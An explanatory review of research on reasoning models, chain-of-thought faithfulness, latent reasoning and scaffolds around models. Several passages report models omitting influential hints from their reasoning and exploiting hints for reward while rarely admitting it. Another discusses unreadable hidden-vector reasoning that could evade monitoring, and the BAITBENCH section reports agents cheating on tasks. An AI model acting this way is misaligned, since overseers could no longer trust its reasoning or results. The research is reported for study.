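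"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of increasing size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the thinking models did better, even when both had the same total number of tokens for repeated attempts. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the thinking models also began to use fewer thinking tokens, though they were far from their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help.

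The results for medium puzzles favour the view that training adds new reasoning ability, because extra attempts did not eliminate the difference in performance. But neither pair consists of a base model and its trained version. Claude had the same training in both modes, and V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes the results for large puzzles. It reports a preliminary test in which models had to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than list the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with very high accuracy, as did three models that Shojaee and colleagues had not tested: o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. All four used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

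A full Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, that is about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit in the Apple study. Even ten disks need 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would list them all without error only 36% of the time. A model that has learned the method can therefore still fail to carry it out in text.

This doesn't explain why the models began to produce less reasoning before they reached their output limit. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so it may test memory more than reasoning. The reply itself notes that each move in this puzzle is easy to choose, whereas the blocks puzzle has many possible moves at each step. The reply includes no tests of programs for the other three puzzles.

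The dispute does not refute the argument that training adds new reasoning abilities, because that argument does not require the abilities to be general. A model can learn to combine string functions and still fail at a long river crossing puzzle. The models in both papers date from the first half of 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### Research mathematics

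Unsolved problems in mathematics are a harder test, because no model can have read the solution. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to the Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

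Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That means it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Nobody could have written the solutions into a script, since nobody knew them. When the model received only one prompt, nobody broke the work into steps or decided what it should try next, so for these problems, at least, a hand-written sequence of prompts was unnecessary.

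Even if a person entered only one prompt, software could have run thousands of attempts, had another model check the results, or divided the work among a team of agents. Without knowing how the model was run, readers can't tell how much of the 9% a single chain of thought would have achieved, or whether a general-purpose script was directing the model.

The manuscripts are also weak evidence on whether reinforcement learning created the ability. A new proof can combine known methods in a way that appears nowhere in the training data, which fits the claim about new combinations. But the base model might have found some of the same proofs in a few thousand attempts, and it may have learned much of its mathematics from worked reasoning in mid-training. To test this, OpenAI could give the base model the same 4,000 problems, software and amount of compute. The computer-checkable proofs would make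 the comparison unusually reliable, because a proof checker rejects lucky guesses.

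## In what sense the reasoning is internal

Reasoning can be "internal" in at least three senses, and models like o1 and R1 fully fit only two of them. People tend to say that a model reasoned internally if it receives one prompt and returns a proof, and to call the steps of a script external.

| What "internal" can mean | A script | A model like o1 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters hold the strategy | Mostly no, because the author's prompts contain it | Yes |
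| The steps come in one uninterrupted generation | No, because a program takes over between calls | Yes, unless the model stops to use a tool |
| The work happens in the model's activations and never appears in the text | Partly, within each call | Partly |

Nobody told R1-Zero how to reason, so its strategies came from its parameters. It writes each chain of thought from start to finish, as does o1, according to OpenAI. It is harder to tell how much of their reasoning does not appear in the written chain.

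### Why written steps add computation

A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of computation before it produces the next token. Each round can handle many parts of the text in parallel, but the model can't add more rounds for a hard question. Writing a token gives it another pass through all 60 layers, and this pass can build on what it has just written.

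Suppose five cups cover five different balls, and a list says which two cups to swap at each turn. A model that answers immediately must find the final arrangement in a fixed number of rounds of computation. It may succeed on short lists, but under a standard conjecture in computer science, no transformer can do this for lists of every length. If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, each step is easy because it depends only on the previous arrangement and the next swap.

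*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the cups, or anything else that moves between a fixed number of states. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also proves this for the reordering of five objects. The model can check whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets if the number of steps grows with the square of the length. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most problems computer scientists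 consider practical.

These proofs concern idealised transformers with the best possible parameters. They show what written steps make possible, but not what a model will learn to do with them.

Scripts can give a model extra computation in the same way, so computational power does not distinguish trained reasoning from prompt chaining. A script could ask for the arrangement after one swap, paste the reply into the next prompt and ask for the next swap. The model would get as many extra passes as it would from writing the whole chain by itself.

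### Cutting the chain short

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought is to stop the chain early and ask for the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of the reasoning, using three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions. Each time, they recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it.

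Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary, and it often came well before the end of the reasoning. Gemma 4 reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the test, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Many of the later sentences began with words of doubt or rechecking, but the answer hardly changed.

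They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for the 2025 AIME by up to 5 in either direction, then asked for the answer again. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary changed 39% of the answers, while altering 20% of those after it changed 5%. The answers therefore depended much more on the earlier text. But altering half the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of the answers, so the model still used the later text to some extent.

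Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model could answer correctly without a chain, so their results can't show how often a chain is necessary. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept such problems in *Reasoning Theater*. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain: asking the model to answer immediately, having a second model read the text, and training a small program, called a probe, to read the answer from the activations.

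On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies mainly on recall, the probe could often predict the answer of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b near the start of the chain, long before it was evident in the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods began close to chance and improved as the chain went on. This pattern was clearest for R1, where the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate. For gpt-oss-120b, some gap between the probe and the reader remained on the hard questions too.

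So a chain can contribute little to the answer on an easy question and be necessary on a hard one. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family affected where the boundary fell more than difficulty did. A single cut-off point is also a simplification, because *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that the few steps with much influence on the answer were mixed in among "decorative" ones that barely affected it.

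### Changing the chain and letting the model continue

A model that has to answer immediately after someone alters its chain has no chance to notice the error. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, let the models go on writing. They took correct chains from nine open reasoning models, cut them at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

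- adding a correct step written by a different model
- rewording the whole chain so far
- filling the last step with random characters
- replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding an invented mathematical fact
- replacing the last step with the start of a chain on another topic

Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times, and was counted as recovering if at least five answers were right. Recovery was close to complete in most cases, though weaker in the smallest model and after early changes. In one example, the altered chain contained a paragraph about the American Civil War in the middle of a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote that the paragraph was off topic and returned to the problem.

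The models could also recover from repeated errors. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added five wrong steps to a chain, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 99.8% after one wrong step. The accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

Recovery often made the chains longer. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened them by 53% in the least affected model and by 665% in the most affected.

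Rewording did the most consistent harm, even though it was meant to preserve the content. Another model rated 92–98% of a sample of reworded chains equivalent to the originals. The rewording removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the more confident style. About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains expressed doubt, compared with about 8% of those after a reworded passage. The chains became 22–62% shorter in seven of the nine models and more than tripled in length in the other two. Accuracy stayed fairly high, but the drop suggests a model's habits of checking depend partly on the style of the text it has already written.

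These results could mean that the models read their chains closely enough to catch mistakes, or that they hardly needed the chains. All nine models could already solve every problem in the test, so after a bad step they could often start again. But responses like the one to the Civil War paragraph depended on what the inserted text was about, which is hard to explain if the models were ignoring that text. A fixed script recovers from a bad step only if its author included a check or if a later prompt leads the model to notice the error.

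### What models leave out of the chain

Even when a written step affects the answer, the chain of thought can omit something else that affected it more. Researchers usually test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether the chain mentions the hint.

The best-known test came from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They used six kinds of hint, and Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer. In some further experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer does not train a model to report how it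 reached that answer.

Reasoning training may still make models more open about what influences their answers. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, while DeepSeek's model without reasoning training did so only 7% of the time.

Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%). A separate keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers,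 so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

The percentages depend on the method. R1 scored 39% in one test and 59% in another, and Young notes that three ways of marking the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Hint tests also cover a narrow case, because a model that follows a hint has found a shortcut and its answer may depend less than usual on its chain. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), 58% of responses in one experiment contained at least one step that substantially affected the answer, but only 15% did when the prompt included a hint. A low score therefore shows that a chain can omit something that influenced the answer, but it doesn't show that the steps are useless when the model is solving a hard problem.

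### Reasoning without written steps

Current models can do a fair amount of reasoning without writing out any steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes a test in which models had to recall uranium's atomic number (92) and the age at which the mathematician Euler died (76), then add them, before writing anything. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the right answer in all 128 attempts.

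Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. The length of question that frontier models can answer with that accuracy has doubled about once a year since 2019.

Meaningless text can also improve accuracy. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots in place of reasoning steps did not help, but such filler now helps many leading models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an experiment by Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that required three linked facts. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found gains in arithmetic for many models, though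 not all. GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time without filler and 100% of the time with it.

Filler of this kind gives the model more room to compute in parallel but, unlike real steps, doesn't let it do a longer series of computations. The numbers from 1 to 300 are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. In the cup problem, a model could not use them to pass on the arrangement after each swap.

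In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measured this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. An ordinary transformer can do short stretches of work in its activations, but longer chains of dependent steps have to go through the written text. O1-style reasoning is therefore only partly internal in the sense of being unwritten.

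Some designs remove this limit by training a model to reason in hidden vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of words. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. Looped transformers pass their activations through the same layers several times. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports a proof that a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, using the same number of repetitions. Such a model could carry out a long series of reasoning steps that nobody can read.

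The reasoning models in the experiments above write their steps as ordinary text, but a developer could change the design without users noticing. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

### Whether the tokens mean what they say

A more radical criticism is that intermediate tokens may not mean what they appear to mean, even when they help a model. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that calling the tokens "thoughts" leads people to trust answers they shouldn't. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy, but argue that they "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning" for a human reader. They suggest that training may simply find extra text that makes a right answer more likely, much as a string of nonsense can sometimes get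 a model past its safety training.

Their main evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored it, and a correct path. They then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each with the search record from a different maze.

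On test mazes like those in their training data, the models trained on swapped records did better than the models trained on correct ones, even though they should have learned nothing useful from the swapped records. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the path, then improved both kinds of model.

| Mazes | Search records in training | Right paths before → after reinforcement learning | Valid records among right paths |
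|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

A model trained on mazes without loops and with no search records found only 10% of the paths, so the records helped greatly, even when they described the wrong maze. In the cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning made the model trained on correct records better at finding paths, while its records became less valid. This did not happen in the mazes without loops.

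The length of the records could also be a misleading sign of how hard a problem was. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long records for grids with no walls, where the search is trivial, and sometimes filled its whole context.

The maze models were small, but Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger, pre-trained language model. The maze models' records may have worked as filler does, by allowing more computation before the models wrote the path, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The path is also a series of written steps, so the models could have done some of that computation while writing it.

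The maze experiments show that intermediate tokens can help without describing how the model found the answer. They don't show that this is true of R1's or o1's tokens, and some evidence from larger models suggests otherwise. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that an "aha" in a chain can't signal a sudden realisation, because the model has no internal state that would change in that way. But Boppana and colleagues found that such moments occurred almost only in responses where their probe detected a large shift in the model's predicted answer, though the shift did not consistently come at the same step as the "aha". The models that von Recum and colleagues tested also rejected false statements and returned from irrelevant topics, so they were using at least some of the ordinary meaning of the text.

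None of this refutes the narrower claim that readers can't rely on a chain of thought as an explanation. Boppana and colleagues themselves found chains of thought in which deliberation continued after the answer was predictable.

### Reading a chain and reading a script

People who oversee AI systems often read chains of thought to look for errors or signs of bad intent. This works best for long, difficult tasks, where the model has to write down intermediate results to use them. It works less well for a decision the model can make in one pass, such as following a hint. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing people a chain of thought, or a summary of one, made them more likely to accept wrong answers they could not check.

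The role of each step is clearer in a script than in a single chain of thought, because a reader can see exactly what the program passed from one call to the next. If the second prompt contains only a list of facts from the first reply, the second reply can't depend on anything else in the original document. In a single chain of thought, the model can draw on the whole question and everything written so far at every step, so a reader can't tell from the text which parts it used. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar distinction for tools. A request to a calculator has to be in a form the calculator can process, whereas a private intermediate token only has to be useful to the model.

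However, a script shows only what passes between calls. Within a call, the model can still leave a hint out of its explanation. Redwood Research estimates that a model like GPT-5.5 can also do work there that would take a person about three minutes, without writing any of it down.

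## Scripts and scaffolds around models that already reason

A model that plans its own reasoning can still benefit from a scaffold, the software around it. Some scaffolds give the model a method or a list of steps to follow. Others leave the reasoning to the model and provide something it lacks, such as tools, memory, feedback or more attempts. For models that already reason, the largest gains have come mainly from the second kind.

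### Many attempts and a tournament

GenCluster, a scaffold from NVIDIA, brought an open-weight model to gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. Samadi and colleagues ran it with gpt-oss-120b. It resembles the procedure behind o1-ioi, but uses a tournament instead of a learned scoring function:

1. The model writes 5,000 programs for each of the contest's 39 subtasks. The scaffold discards any that don't compile.
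2. As in the o1-ioi procedure, the scaffold runs the solutions on test inputs made and checked by the model's own programs, and groups the solutions that give identical outputs.
3. Each group enters its solution with the longest reasoning in the tournament. This solution meets ten randomly chosen opponents, and the model judges which of each pair is better.
4. The scaffold submits solutions from the groups with the most wins, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem.

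Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs:

| How the scaffold chose its submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| At random | 300 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314 |
| Tournament between random members of each group | 406 |
| Tournament between the members with the longest reasoning | 447 |

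Voting hardly helped, probably because correct answers to such hard problems were too rare to win. Most of the improvement came from the tournament, in which the model that had written the programs also judged them. GenCluster therefore relies on the model's reasoning both to solve the problems and to compare the solutions, without suggesting an algorithm.

The score of 447 would have ranked 26th, ten points above the best silver medallist, though it comes from a single run. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, and the tournament took about 7.3 billion more. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, the score was 332.

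### Checking and revising proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, prescribed more of the process. They worked on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write full proofs. One model does all the work, following a fixed series of prompts:

1. It writes a solution, under instructions that stress rigour and forbid guessing.
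2. It reviews and improves its solution.
3. It acts as a grader and lists any errors or unjustified steps.
4. It can then check whether the listed problems are real.
5. It revises the solution, and the program returns to step 3.

The program accepts a proof only if it passes the grading step five times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the scaffold solved five of the six problems. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had let each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose one for human graders to mark. The three models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% that way. Huang and Yang report their result as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. They offer the proofs themselves as evidence of correctness. They did not equalize the number of tokens the two methods used.

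A second test provides stronger evidence because MathArena ran the scaffold itself. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the scaffold and 57.7% without it.

Part of the gain came from letting the model use more thinking tokens on a single solution. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request, and its first attempt at an olympiad problem almost always used them all. Thirty-two separate attempts allow about a million tokens in total, but each attempt is still held to the same limit. The review and revision steps let the model continue from its earlier work. A model with a higher limit might gain less from this scaffold, though it could still benefit from the checking.

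Hints about the mathematics mattered less. In their first experiments, Huang and Yang told Gemini to try induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. When they removed these hints, the scaffold still solved both problems but needed more compute.

### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

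ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two setups. The standard setup is the same for models from every company, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, including these four (costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000):

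| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapted setup was cheaper at every level, so higher spending can't explain the gain. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows a similar gap. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 100%, while Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes an ARC Prize score of 70.3% on the standard setup.

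OpenAI had pointed out the problem before either model came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the official setup as of July, which discarded all of the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to interpret the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official setup had also put the model in unfamiliar conditions.

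Retained reasoning may not explain the whole gain. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at a reasoning effort of "none", which should have left little private reasoning to keep. A fuller record of the game may have been enough to produce that score, but ARC Prize's scores don't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction.

The setup accounted for the gap between the two scores, but it kept and summarised Astra's own work rather than giving it a strategy for the games. Astra still had to find the rules and plan its moves, so the headline in The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far.

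According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI in July that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It has since decided to report results from both a standard setup, which compares models through the same simple interface, and an adapted one, which measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

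ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model run its own code. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead, procedures that a person might otherwise have scripted. In a maze game, it began with a maze solver, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

### Coding agents with the model held fixed

Several studies of coding agents have found much smaller effects. They keep the model the same and change the scaffold around it.

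Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. The same model's success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was even borderline statistically significant. The OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The two scaffolds count tokens differently, and Vats and Golev think this may explain part of the gap.

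Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared AI companies' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. The company's scaffold did 1.25 points worse with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points better with GPT-5.5. But the 95% interval for Opus ran from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better, so the study doesn't show that the scaffolds were equally good. The Opus average also combines a 9.0-point deficit for Anthropic's scaffold on 61 tasks from real software projects with a 23.7-point lead on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test.

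Neither study shows how much the scores would have changed if the researchers had simply run the same scaffold again. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this with seven models and three scaffolds. On 45 hard programming tasks, they counted how many outcomes changed between two runs:

| What changed between the runs | Share of tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
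| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Changing the scaffold therefore affected the results about as much as repeating the same runs. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were 5 points or less.

The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds on the larger set. This may be partly because OpenCode did not let the model continue a reply that had reached the length limit. Replies were cut off this way in 34 attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of one rival on the 45 hard tasks, but less than 2 points ahead on the larger set.

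In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analyzed public results from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Among leaderboard entries where the same models appear in several scaffolds, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and particular pairings of the two for 5%. These shares come from only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

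Some comparisons still show large gaps between scaffolds. On *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents respect constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could reverse the ranking of two models. A Claude model led a GPT model by 36 to 31 out of 63 in one scaffold and trailed it by 22 to 33 in another. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single model's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds. Without repeated runs, some of these differences may be noise. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

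### Why both findings can hold

The coding studies mostly compare complete products. Claude Code, OpenCode and their rivals all let a model read files, run commands, see the results and try again. Switching between them changes how the model does these things, but rarely stops it from doing any of them. GenCluster adds a good way to choose among thousands of attempts, and the ARC-AGI-3 adapter adds a better memory, which the systems they were compared with lacked.

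This also limits what Bulut's percentages can show. They measure how much results vary among the scaffolds people have submitted, and leave out any effect those scaffolds have in common. If every scaffold raised every model's ability by the same amount, scaffolds would account for none of the variation, however large that amount was.

A strong model can often make up for a missing part of its scaffold. In separate tests, Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools and the command line from Claude Code. Both times, the number of the 45 hard problems that Claude Opus 5 solved stayed within one of its usual total. Models have a harder time making up for a scaffold that cuts off their replies or discards their earlier work. OpenCode's largest deficit, Gemini's thinking limit and the old ARC-AGI-3 setup all involved limits of this kind.

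*MultiVerse* (2026), a test of tool use, found only a slight tendency for weaker models to gain more from a full scaffold. A model that scored 10 points lower in a minimal scaffold gained about 0.65 points more from a full one. The gain was hard to predict for any particular model and scaffold.

A scaffold can also supply knowledge that a weaker model lacks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini to use on theory-of-mind tests, which ask what people believe or intend. With many of these scaffolds, the small model scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 did without one. It scored higher still with a scaffold designed by people. These scaffolds are closer to older scripts, because the builder has already worked out something about how to approach the questions.

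### Whether training absorbs scaffolds

If a scaffold reliably improves results, a developer can try to train the model to do the same thing without it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that this will happen to systems in which several copies of a model share a task. It cites as a precedent the prompt "Let's think step by step", which became largely unnecessary once developers trained models to reason.

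Epoch AI's main example of a scripted team is Anthropic's Claude Research, in which one copy of the model directs others. Anthropic's instructions set the roles of some copies and how many to start for each kind of task. On an internal test, the team outperformed a single copy of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% and used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI expects models to learn such choices by trial and error, because the right number of copies and division of work depend on details that nobody can specify in advance. It suggests that Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, means something similar when he says that research on teams of agents should apply the "Bitter Lesson". This is Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

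Results from programming contests partly support this prediction. OpenAI found that o3 did some of the checking that people had scripted for o1-ioi. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) left more of the work to the model in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. GenCluster had split each problem into subtasks, whereas their scaffold, GenCorrect, provides the whole problem and lets the model choose which subtasks to work on. Their training data also included examples of a stronger model improving an earlier solution, so the model had already been trained on the kind of revision that GenCorrect requires.

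GenCorrect runs for up to five rounds. In each one, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the scaffold submits ten that differ from one another. The next round's prompt includes the scores these earned and three of the earlier programs. These are the scores of a small NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters on the 2025 olympiad:

| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 |
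| Original model, best results from 200 attempts | 272 |
| After training on worked solutions, one attempt | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning as well, one attempt | 291 |
| Fully trained model with GenCorrect | 468 |

One attempt by the trained model beat the best results from 200 attempts by the original, so training helped more than the extra attempts did. GenCorrect then added 177 points, more than the 161 from training. Ficek and colleagues did not test a version trained without the examples of revision, so their results don't show how much those examples helped. They later entered a larger model, with a version of the scaffold adapted to the contest, in an unofficial live run at the 2026 olympiad. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27.

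During training, a model can learn what a script would otherwise tell it about how to work, such as when to check an answer or how to divide a problem. The scaffold still has to supply information that doesn't exist until the model acts, such as the score that a contest's graders give to a new program. A trained model also needs software to run thousands of attempts at once.

Training can make a model more dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run in another. Before this training, their scores varied far less between scaffolds. Training models with their reasoning retained may create a similar dependence.

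Google DeepMind's number theory results from December 2026 show that teams of agents are still useful with frontier models. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* reports that a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. This counts against the idea that strong models no longer need scaffolding. It is weaker evidence against Epoch AI's prediction that teams will become more common but models will learn to organise them.

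A model trained to direct copies of itself would decide when to start a copy, what to ask it and how to use the reply. The easiest case is probably a copy that receives one request and returns one result. Anthropic finds that current agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools in this way, but have trouble treating each other as separate agents that persist over time. Epoch AI accepts that teams cost more and offer large gains only on tasks that divide into fairly independent parts. Even a well-trained model would therefore do some tasks better alone.

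### Scaffolds in safety tests

Safety testers often want to know what a model could do for someone trying to misuse it. If they use a poor scaffold, they may underestimate the danger. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup but 98.0% when it could keep its earlier work.

The same problem can affect tests of dangerous abilities. *SWE-Test* (2026) measures how well models find software vulnerabilities. Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% of the time in a neutral scaffold and 16.7% in its developer's own scaffold. For Qwen3.7-Max, the rates were 0.0% and 13.3%. A tester who used only the neutral scaffold might have concluded that Qwen3.7-Max could not do the task at all. However, *SWE-Test* made this comparison for only two models, and Arjmandi found no consistent advantage for companies' own scaffolds in ordinary coding.

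Scaffolds can also change how often a model misbehaves. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks that contain tempting shortcuts and measures how often the agents cheat. When it moved two models from their developers' scaffolds to a shared one, cheating rose by 4.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These shifts are small compared with the overall rates, which were above 50% for both models in either scaffold.

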